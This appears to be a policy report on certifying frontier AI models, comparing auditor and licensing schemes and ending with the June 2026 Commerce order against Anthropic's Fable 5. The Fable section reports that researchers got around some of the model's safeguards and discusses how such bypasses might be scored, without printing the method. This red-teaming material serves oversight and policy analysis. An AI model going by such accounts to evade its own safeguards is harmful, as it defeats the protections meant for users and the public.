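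Monitoring can make up for some of this because it produces far more evidence than any test before release. A service with 10 million requests a day and a failure rate of one in a million will fail about ten times a day, so a good monitor should notice within hours. That is quick enough for bad medical advice, which the developer can correct before it harms many people, but it may be too late for a mass-casualty attack, where one failure can be enough. The developer also can't monitor copies of the model that run on other people's computers.

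The process certificate is therefore a good basis for small updates within limits the certifier has agreed in advance. A model with clearly greater abilities, or one with downloadable weights, needs its own assessment before release. After that assessment, a developer that keeps control of the weights can begin with a limited release. In 30 days, 10,000 users making ten requests a day each would produce 3 million requests. That is enough to show a failure rate below one in a million if the monitor detects every failure that occurs and finds none. Few of those users will be attackers, so the result would apply only to ordinary use, and the certifier would still need experts to try to break the safeguards.

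## Licensing and checking private certifiers

A regulator that lacks the staff to run such tests and review safety cases can license private firms to do both. It then relies on those firms to report bad news about the developers who pay them.

### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023, as King notes. The government would set the outcome it wants and license private regulators that compete to achieve it. Each company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. For example, a government could allow driverless taxis one serious crash per 10 million miles. One private regulator might require extra sensors and another might inspect the software every week. The government would accept either method if the taxis stayed within the limit.

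The main arguments for licensing private certifiers are speed and expertise. A legislature can take years to amend a technical rule, but a private certifier can replace an outdated test as soon as it has a better one. King expects licensed certifiers to attract former employees of AI companies, insurance specialists and experts from government AI safety institutes. He thinks competition will keep standards high, because developers will avoid a certifier that is slow, incompetent or expensive.

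Developers have a financial reason to choose a lenient certifier. Suppose a strict certifier rejects 20% of models at the first attempt and a lenient one rejects 5%, and each rejection costs the developer $50 million in delays. The lenient certifier saves the developer an average of $7.5 million per model. If the usual fee is $5 million, the strict certifier would cost the developer more even if it charged nothing.

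The government's remedy is to watch outcomes and take away the licence of any private certifier whose clients do badly. This could work for taxis. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year should have no more than 20 serious crashes, so 40 would be obvious within a year. The remedy works badly for mass-casualty attacks. If the limit on the risk of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year and a lax certifier lets its clients' combined risk reach 1 in 1,000, there is still a 99% chance that no attack happens in ten years. The licensing agency therefore has to judge certifiers by examining their methods and repeating some of their work.

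### How the EU approves notified bodies

The AI Act's rules for notified bodies, in Articles 28 to 39, are the most complete procedure now in law for approving certifiers, although they cover high-risk systems and not frontier models. A testing firm that wants to certify face-recognition software, for example, applies to its country's notifying authority, the public body that approves and supervises certifiers. The authority checks the firm's expertise, security, insurance and independence. Neither the firm nor its staff may have helped to design, sell or use the systems they assess, and they may not do consulting work that would compromise their independence. The firm must also be independent of the developer's competitors, who could benefit if the developer's system failed the assessment.

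The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the firm holds an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. After that, the firm can issue certificates valid throughout the EU.

Developers may choose any notified body approved for their type of system, including one from another country. One lax national authority could therefore weaken certification everywhere, because developers could all go to the firms it approved. To guard against this, the Act lets the Commission investigate a notified body and ask the country that approved it to act. If the country does not, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the approval itself.

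When a firm loses its approval, the certificates it properly issued remain valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the certified system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for it. The second condition can be met only if another body has the expertise and enough staff.

### Registration in California and audits in Illinois

California has two new laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. Both became law on 9 September 2026.

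AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering with the Government Operations Agency. An auditor registers by supplying contact details, any professional certifications and a description of its methods. The law does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence, so registration is much weaker than a licence.

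Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the developer in the past 12 months. An individual auditor may not look for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version of the law also banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them start the next day, so an auditor who hopes for an offer has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

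SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary status for auditors, that of independent verification organization (IVO). By January 2028, the same agency must set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must disclose the tests and methods they propose to use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An IVO may charge market rates, but its fee must not depend on its findings. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, included a state commission on AI standards, but the final law does not.

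No developer has to hire an IVO. One incentive to do so is that a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, though the audit does not settle the case. California now has rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to use one.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Trump administration opposes such state laws, but the Illinois House passed this one by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

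Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and that the fee cannot depend on the result. The fee rule stops a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. If an annual audit costs $3 million and an auditor usually keeps a client for six years, a harsh first report puts $15 million of future fees at risk.

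Nobody licenses these auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "demonstrated competence", but the developer first judges who has it. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted version and send it to the state. Even when officials ask for the report, the developer may leave out trade secrets and security details. The penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to the developer and not to a careless auditor.

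The first audits may also reveal little. The duties to have a safety framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so an early audit would examine procedures the company had barely used. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first report.

### Two different judgements under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test every model for hacking ability and to restrict access to any model that scores above 80%. A compliance auditor checks whether the company ran the tests and restricted a model that scored 84%. But the framework is adequate only if 80% is low enough and the restrictions would stop a determined criminal. A company that set the threshold at 99% could pass every compliance audit while selling a very dangerous model.

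The FRONTIER Act would assign these judgements to different certifiers. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check compliance, and the auditor would not need a licence. Very large developers would also hire a licensed IVO to judge adequacy. The June draft had given both tasks to IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). King defends the split because checking compliance takes much less work, so smaller developers avoid the more expensive review. Their frameworks would still have to meet minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department, but no outside expert would have to judge whether the frameworks were adequate.

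To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan that describes its tests, its staff and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the IVO is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The IVO would report at least once every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad report from the government. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether the response was enough. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

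The U.S. House of Representatives text would have IVOs accept safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like the choice of a risk limit, that comparison is partly moral, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Developers would then prefer the IVO that gave more weight to the benefits. The Under Secretary should set one risk limit for all IVOs and let them compete on how well they measure the risk.

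The bill also leaves unclear what happens if a developer ignores its IVO's recommendations. It requires the developer to describe its response to each recommendation but not to follow it. Commerce could add that duty by regulation. Otherwise, the main way to force a change would be the Secretary's emergency power, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. An IVO could keep its licence by proving that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This defence gives IVOs a strong reason to report every danger, but it may also encourage them to list many minor concerns so that they can later point to whichever one mattered. The regulations should therefore require IVOs to rank the concerns they report.

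An injured person would have much less power over an IVO. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless the victim proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, so an IVO that was only careless would owe nothing for such harm. The argument for this protection is that a firm with $50 million in annual fees couldn't insure itself against a $100 billion disaster, and few firms would enter the market without it. But the bill could have capped an IVO's liability at a few years' fees, which would have kept some of the incentive to be careful.

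The duty to hire an IVO would begin at least a year after the government licensed the first one that could take clients, so it would never begin if no firm qualified. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

### Access and levels of assurance

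An independent certifier can still miss a danger if the developer controls what it sees. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the inside of models, training methods, the allocation of computing power and records of safety decisions, and to interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

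Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-1 is the best that current practice achieves, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they set as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

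Suppose a developer reports that its model gave no help with biological weapons in testing. An auditor at AAL-1 might run some tests on the same model and read the developer's summary. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the full results, ask the testers whether managers had left out any unfavorable findings, and check whether employees were using a more capable model internally. A company that kept two sets of records could still fool an AAL-2 auditor.

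Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that test or insure AI, and so would gain from more auditing. The paper's levels are still useful because they discourage a certifier from claiming more than its evidence supports. A regulator could require every certificate to state its level.

The laws differ in how much access they give auditors. Illinois gives them "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work but does not mention interviews or tests of the developer's systems. The FRONTIER Act would give its auditors and IVOs access to records, staff and systems, and an IVO would have to report any important limit on its access. AB 1405 requires Californian auditors to describe gaps in their evidence but gives them no right to obtain the missing evidence.

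Brundage and colleagues also want a certificate to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it fail, for instance after a major change to the model. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, as it would give an IVO seven days to report a conclusion that its earlier favourable finding was no longer valid.

### An experiment with polluting factories

All these schemes let developers choose and pay their certifiers. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment run there with the state's environmental regulator.

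They took 473 factories and randomly selected about half for a new system. The other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for proper work.
- Other technicians returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements.
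- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the technicians.

Under the old system, many readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors were making them up. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles from their chimneys, but 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The same auditors became more honest under the new system, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

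Factories under the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other factories, which is roughly the difference between a typical factory and one cleaner than 58% of its peers. The worst polluters accounted for most of the fall. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that broke the limits badly.

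The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the factories got all of them together. The repeated measurements may have produced most of the effect, and random assignment little of it. The results may also not apply well to frontier AI. Two experts can honestly disagree about whether a model would help a terrorist, whereas a second technician can measure the same chimney and get a similar number. That disagreement would make it harder to prove that an auditor had lied and to reward accuracy. The parts of a certifier's work that another team can repeat, such as testing a model with a fixed set of dangerous requests, are most like the Gujarat measurements.

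### Three failures of certification

#### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

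The rating agencies relied on summaries of the loans and did not check the details, so they could not tell whether borrowers had told the truth about their incomes. They also had little reason to be pessimistic, because a bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only the ones whose ratings it used. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system in which a board would assign an agency to each security, but the SEC never adopted one.

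A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in Illinois, would stop a developer from paying only for a favorable result, but the developer could still discuss a certifier's likely conclusions before signing a contract. The EU rule that a company may not apply to two notified bodies at once has a similar gap, because informal conversations don't count as applications.

#### PIP breast implants

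The French company PIP sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality system. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so the staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. It did not have the implants tested or inspect the company's business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or inspect business records, but had to investigate if it saw evidence that a product might break the rules. A Paris appeal court found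 TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

The certifier's main weakness in this case was that it saw only what the company chose to show it. A frontier developer could similarly give a certifier a safer version of its model and sell a different one. The certifier could check for this by buying access as an ordinary customer and comparing the answers with those of the model it tested, or by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights it tested and the weights in use. After the scandal, the EU required notified bodies for medical devices to make surprise visits at least once every five years. The AI Act lets notified bodies visit but does not require surprise visits.

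#### The Boeing 737 MAX

In American aviation, a manufacturer's employees can do much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing employed the people who did this for the 737 MAX. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee found that some of them raised safety concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure.

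The FAA's staff could not see some of the most important evidence. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the new flight-control program activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. A Boeing employee who wanted to speak up had to weigh public safety against the wishes of an employer that was rushing to catch up with Airbus.

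Delegation has an advantage, because the people who built a system usually understand it best. This is also true of frontier AI, so a regulator will need to rely on developers' staff for some of the work. It should give those employees a direct way to contact the government and protect them legally if they use it. They should also be required to report dangerous test results, even when their formal task is something else.

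### A checklist for any scheme

A legislature can use seven questions to judge a scheme for private certifiers.

1. **Assignment:** does someone other than the developer choose the certifier?
2. **Payment:** does the money come from a source the developer doesn't control?
3. **Rotation:** must the certifier change after a fixed period?
4. **Access:** can the certifier see the model, the records and the staff without relying on the developer's goodwill?
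5. **Rechecks:** does another team repeat some of the work?
6. **Liability:** does a careless certifier have to pay for some of the harm?
7. **Loss of licence:** can a public body stop a bad certifier from working?

A small market makes some of these safeguards harder to arrange. With six developers and three licensed certifiers, the regulator could assign each certifier two clients at random and let a developer object only if there is a conflict of interest. A new certifier may need months to understand a developer's systems, so each assignment could last three years. If every developer paid $12 million a year into a pool and each certification cost $11 million, $6 million would be left for rechecks.

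Assigning certifiers to developers also reduces the number of rechecks the regulator needs. Suppose developers choose their certifiers, a lenient certifier earns an extra $5 million a year from the clients it attracts, and its licence is worth $40 million in future profits. Leniency pays unless the yearly chance of losing the licence is more than 12.5%. If each certifier writes one report a year and a recheck detects leniency half the time, the regulator has to recheck more than a quarter of all reports. If the regulator assigns the clients, leniency brings in no extra business, so fewer rechecks should be enough.

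The regulator's threat to remove a licence has to be believable. If one of three certifiers closes, the other two must each take on 50% more work, and a regulator that fears the disruption may tolerate poor work. It could prepare by licensing more firms than it needs and keeping a small in-house team to take over urgent cases. Fines and temporary bans on new clients would also give it milder penalties to use before removing a licence. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, like the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies.

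| Item | EU notified bodies | California | Illinois | FRONTIER Act: compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act: IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | No; developer chooses | No; developer chooses | No; developer chooses | No; developer chooses | No; developer chooses a licensed firm |
| Payment | No; developer pays | No; developer pays, and an IVO's fee can't depend on the result | No; developer pays, and the fee can't depend on the result | No; developer pays, and the fee can't depend on the result | No; developer pays, under conflict-of-interest rules still to come |
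| Rotation | No | No; only a 12-month bar on some former employees | No | No | No |
| Access | Partly; the trained model only as a last resort | No right of access | Partly; "materials" only | Yes; records, staff and systems | Yes; records, staff and systems |
| Rechecks | Partly; authorities can test products | Partly; the state can investigate complaints | No | No | Yes; the government can order one at any time |
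| Liability | Partly; insurance is normally compulsory, and national law decides claims | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | Almost none |
| Loss of licence | Yes | Partly; removal from the register or loss of IVO status | No licence to lose | No licence to lose | Yes |

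## Making each decision lawful and open to challenge

Developers forced to withdraw a model and people endangered by a lax decision will both ask what entitled the regulator to decide as it did. The answer differs for classification, certification and quantitative limits, so each needs its own safeguards.

### Three sources of legitimacy

A decision is legitimate if the people it binds have good reason to accept it, even when they dislike it. In his work on the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. A decision can gain it through representation, when the people affected take part or elect those who decide, or through good results. Another political scientist, Vivien Schmidt, later added fair procedure, which includes openness, competence and a willingness to listen.

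In most technical fields, regulators earn much of their trust through good results. Few passengers know who wrote the rules on aircraft wings, but they can see that airliners rarely crash. A regulator of mass-casualty risks can't earn trust this way because attacks are too rare to show whether its rules work, so it has to rely more on representation and procedure.

Accountability is a narrower idea. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines it as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or parliamentary committee. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences. A regulator that only posts its reasons online is open but not accountable, because nobody can make it correct a bad decision.

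### What each function needs

Choosing a risk limit is partly a moral decision, so it needs a political mandate. The regulator could estimate the effects of two or three possible limits, and legislators could then vote for one.

Legislators may want to avoid such a vote, because approving a limit means accepting some deaths in writing. A Dutch decree of 2004 barred new homes near hazardous factories wherever a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed one in a million. For accidents that could kill many people at once, it gave only a guideline and left the decision to local authorities, who had to explain each time why they accepted the risk.

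A regulator should publish its criteria and hold a hearing before it classifies a company, and the company should be able to ask for reconsideration. In 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, designated the insurer MetLife as a company whose failure could threaten the financial system. MetLife had received a written explanation and a hearing, but it sued, and in 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation. The council had not assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to financial trouble, although its own guidance had promised such an assessment, and it had refused to consider what the designation would cost.

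The published guidance protected MetLife from an arbitrary decision, but it also gave a rich company's lawyers grounds for a challenge. A regulator that designates a frontier model should expect a similar challenge and record a finding on every criterion it has published.

A developer that is refused a certificate needs written reasons and an appeal to someone other than the certifier. The AI Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions. Developers won't challenge certificates they were wrongly granted, so outsiders need a way to do so. A security researcher who gets a certified model to plan a cyberattack should be able to send the evidence to the regulator in confidence and receive a reasoned answer within, say, 30 days. The AI Act provides part of this by letting anyone complain to a national authority about a breach, and letting a firm that builds on a general-purpose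 model complain to the AI Office about the model's developer.

Outsiders find it harder than developers to challenge a decision in court. In the United States, a plaintiff must usually show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. In the EU, someone challenging a decision addressed to another company must normally show that it affects them individually. A developer losing $10 million a day easily meets either test, but one of 70 million people who each face a slightly higher risk of death will probably meet neither. Most lawsuits will therefore challenge strict decisions, which gives the regulator a reason to be lenient. A public advocate with the right to appeal against certificates and exemptions could partly offset this. Many American states already fund an advocate to represent consumers when power companies seek price increases.

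| Function | Who decides | Who is heard | What is published | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a risk limit | The legislature, on the regulator's proposal | The public, developers, independent experts and foreign governments | The options, their estimated effects and the reasons for the choice | The legislature at fixed dates; courts on legality only |
| Classification | The regulator, under criteria in the law | The developer before the decision; others in writing | The criteria, and each decision with its reasons | The regulator on reconsideration, then a court |
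| Certification | The certifier | The developer, and anyone with evidence that a certificate is wrong | The certificate, its conditions and a summary of the reasons | The regulator, then a court, at the request of the developer or a public advocate |

### How far EU law allows delegation

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a law can let the Commission supplement or amend that law's "non-essential elements". Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must settle the essential elements. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on border patrols at sea because they gave guards powers to stop and search ships. These powers involved political choices and affected fundamental rights, so the legislature had to decide on them.

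By that reasoning, a first numerical limit on deaths from AI would almost certainly be an essential element, and the Commission could not add one to the AI Act by itself. Article 290 restricts classification less. The Commission can amend the compute trigger, for example, though either Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. But the Commission could hardly use this power to extend a class for the most advanced models to all software. Article 290 covers only rules of general application, so it does not restrict decisions to designate one model or certify one product.

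The Meroni doctrine limits the powers EU institutions can delegate to other bodies. In 1958 the Court of Justice found that the Commission's predecessor had wrongly given private bodies wide discretion over a scheme to subsidize scrap metal. It held that an institution could delegate only clearly defined executive powers and had to supervise their use. The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency ban certain trades in an emergency, because the law set precise conditions for a ban and courts could review any ban the agency imposed.

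The AI Office largely avoids the doctrine because it is part of the Commission. A separate EU agency for AI would be subject to it. The agency could certify models against a fixed standard and probably designate them under detailed criteria, but it could not choose the acceptable level of risk.

### How far American law allows delegation

Under the American nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates the power to make rules. This mainly restricts how an agency sets risk limits, since one told only to make AI safe would be choosing the policy itself. The restriction is weak in practice. The Supreme Court has struck down laws under the doctrine only in 1935, and in 2025 it upheld a subsidy programme for telephone and internet services by six votes to three. An instruction to keep catastrophic risk "acceptable" would probably survive,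 though a law that listed the considerations to weigh would be easier to defend in court.

The private nondelegation doctrine is stricter, and it matters most for certifiers and self-regulatory organizations (SROs). Thomas explains that an SRO's rules cannot take effect without government approval, and that some courts also want the supervising agency to have the power to edit them. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind the horse-racing SRO because the Federal Trade Commission could only accept or reject its rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change them. The doctrine also affects individual decisions. If a developer needed a private certifier's approval before releasing a model, a government agency should be able to overrule a refusal. Thomas would give the supervisor its own enforcement powers partly for this reason.

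Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear permission from Congress. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from shifting electricity production away from coal under a vague provision of an old law. An agency that used an old statute to create a new licensing class for frontier models, set a national risk limit or make certificates compulsory would face the same objection. A statute that plainly assigned these functions would remove most of that objection. Lawyers dispute how far the doctrine applies to national-security powers.

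The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* mostly affects classification. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but now they decide for themselves what the law means. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, a judge would settle whether a subsidiary that a developer owns directly counts as an "affiliate". Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency, such as the size of a trigger, and judges then check only that the agency stayed within the bounds and gave good reasons. The decision has less effect on limits and certificates, where most disputes are about evidence.

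### The Fable 5 restrictions

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model made by Anthropic off the market. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June, both running on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for selected partners who used it in cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

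On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

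Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June for a list of approved organizations. Lutnick announced on 30 June that he had withdrawn the controls, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day.

#### The standard

Lutnick relied on a regulation against exports for military-intelligence use in certain countries, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. He wrote that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he still restricted nationals of every foreign country, and did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

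It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user only sends questions and receives answers, without seeing the weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover. Commerce might argue that a rival could train a copy of the model on enough of its answers. The Harvard essay calls this argument weak, because engineers can also work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the rule on showing technology to foreigners does not cover finished programs.

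*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) raises a narrower theory, that some individual answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build software for cyberattacks. On that theory, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because they had not traditionally covered it.

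Even if the order was lawful, it set no level of danger at which Commerce would act and no test that Anthropic could pass to have the restrictions on its models lifted. Fortune (2026) reports that officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a standard that would score any bypass of a model's safeguards on four points: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could adopt these criteria, but it should itself set the score that leads to a suspension, since Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

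#### The evidence

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described a grave flaw that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic described a few minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

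If Anthropic was right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, and removing Fable because of it made nobody safer. But the company was judging its own product, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders check either account. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which is some evidence for its account.

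Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such assessments happen at CAISI, the department's AI testing office. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones are extremely strong. Kessler's and Anthropic's statements can both be true, because strong safeguards can have one serious weakness, and a hearing could have established whether Fable's did.

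#### The notice

Anthropic had tested Fable with the government before release and, according to a person close to the company, had received approval. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* cites an unnamed source who said officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and told the company to roll back the models, without explaining the threat. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Sacks says instead that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused.

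Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the flaw depends on which account is right. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce about this in a letter with 12 questions on the order's legal basis, evidence and criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The letter was a weak form of accountability because individual members cannot compel an answer. Kessler's testimony was a stronger form, but it came after the restrictions had ended.

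#### The appeal

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires American agencies to consult the public on new rules, and it lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most decisions on export controls from these provisions. A company gets a hearing before it has to pay a civil penalty, but Anthropic could have got one only by disobeying the order and risking prosecution.

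The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeal from an administrative action* also lets a person harmed by one of the bureau's decisions ask the Under Secretary to reconsider it. The Under Secretary was Kessler, who worked for Lutnick, the man who had signed the letter. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, concluded in 1991 that the exemption for export controls was unnecessary and that Congress should repeal it.

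Courts can still hear a claim that an official has exceeded the powers a statute grants. Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable, made such a claim on 23 June, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never rule on whether it was lawful.

The government lifted the restrictions after negotiating with Anthropic. In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for its future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. The conditions are sensible, but they extend beyond the two models in the order and bind only one company. Kessler told the committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary process for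 new models. Developers still can't tell what would lead the bureau to use those tools.

The order also followed a bitter dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Without a published standard, the government could not easily rebut a charge of retaliation, although these facts do not prove it.

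### Emergency powers with a quick review

An emergency can justify acting before a hearing. Suppose officials estimate a 10% chance that a new flaw is serious, and a serious flaw would cause $500 million of damage a day, so the expected damage is $50 million a day. If switching the model off costs its users $30 million a day, officials should switch it off and hold the hearing afterwards. If tests two days later reduce the chance to 1%, the expected damage falls to $5 million a day, and each further day of suspension does $25 million more harm than good. The review has to come quickly because new evidence can remove the justification for the order within days.

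American aviation law has a review of this kind. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's or airline's certificate immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency, and the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, must rule on that within five days and on the whole appeal within 60. On a similar timetable, Anthropic could have had an outside ruling by 19 June.

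The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would clearly improve on the June order by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The flaw Anthropic described would not meet that standard, but the one Sacks described might. A developer could probably also ask a court to set aside an arbitrary suspension, because the Administrative Procedure Act exemption covers export controls, not AI law in general.

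The Secretary should also have to give written reasons on the day of any order made under a power of this kind, and the order should expire after perhaps 14 days unless the Secretary renews it with new evidence. Congress would also have to restrict the older export-control power. Otherwise, a Secretary who could not show an imminent catastrophe could send another export-control letter instead.

### Challenging a decision that rests on secret tests

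Officials sometimes have a good reason to withhold evidence. If Commerce had published the exact prompts that got around Fable's safeguards, anyone could have used them. But secrecy also protects weak evidence from criticism, and officials can't always be trusted to tell the two situations apart.

Nguyen and colleagues propose tiered disclosure, in which the public sees ratings, the developer receives confidential findings, and details of dangerous abilities are classified. They want the tiers in place from the start because officials tend to classify more and more without defined limits. In the Fable case, the public could have learned how severe the bypass was and whether other models had the same weakness. Anthropic could have received the prompts and results, while intelligence about foreign spies stayed secret. Attackers can learn that a flaw exists even from a rating, so the regulator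 might need to delay publishing it until the developer has fixed the flaw.

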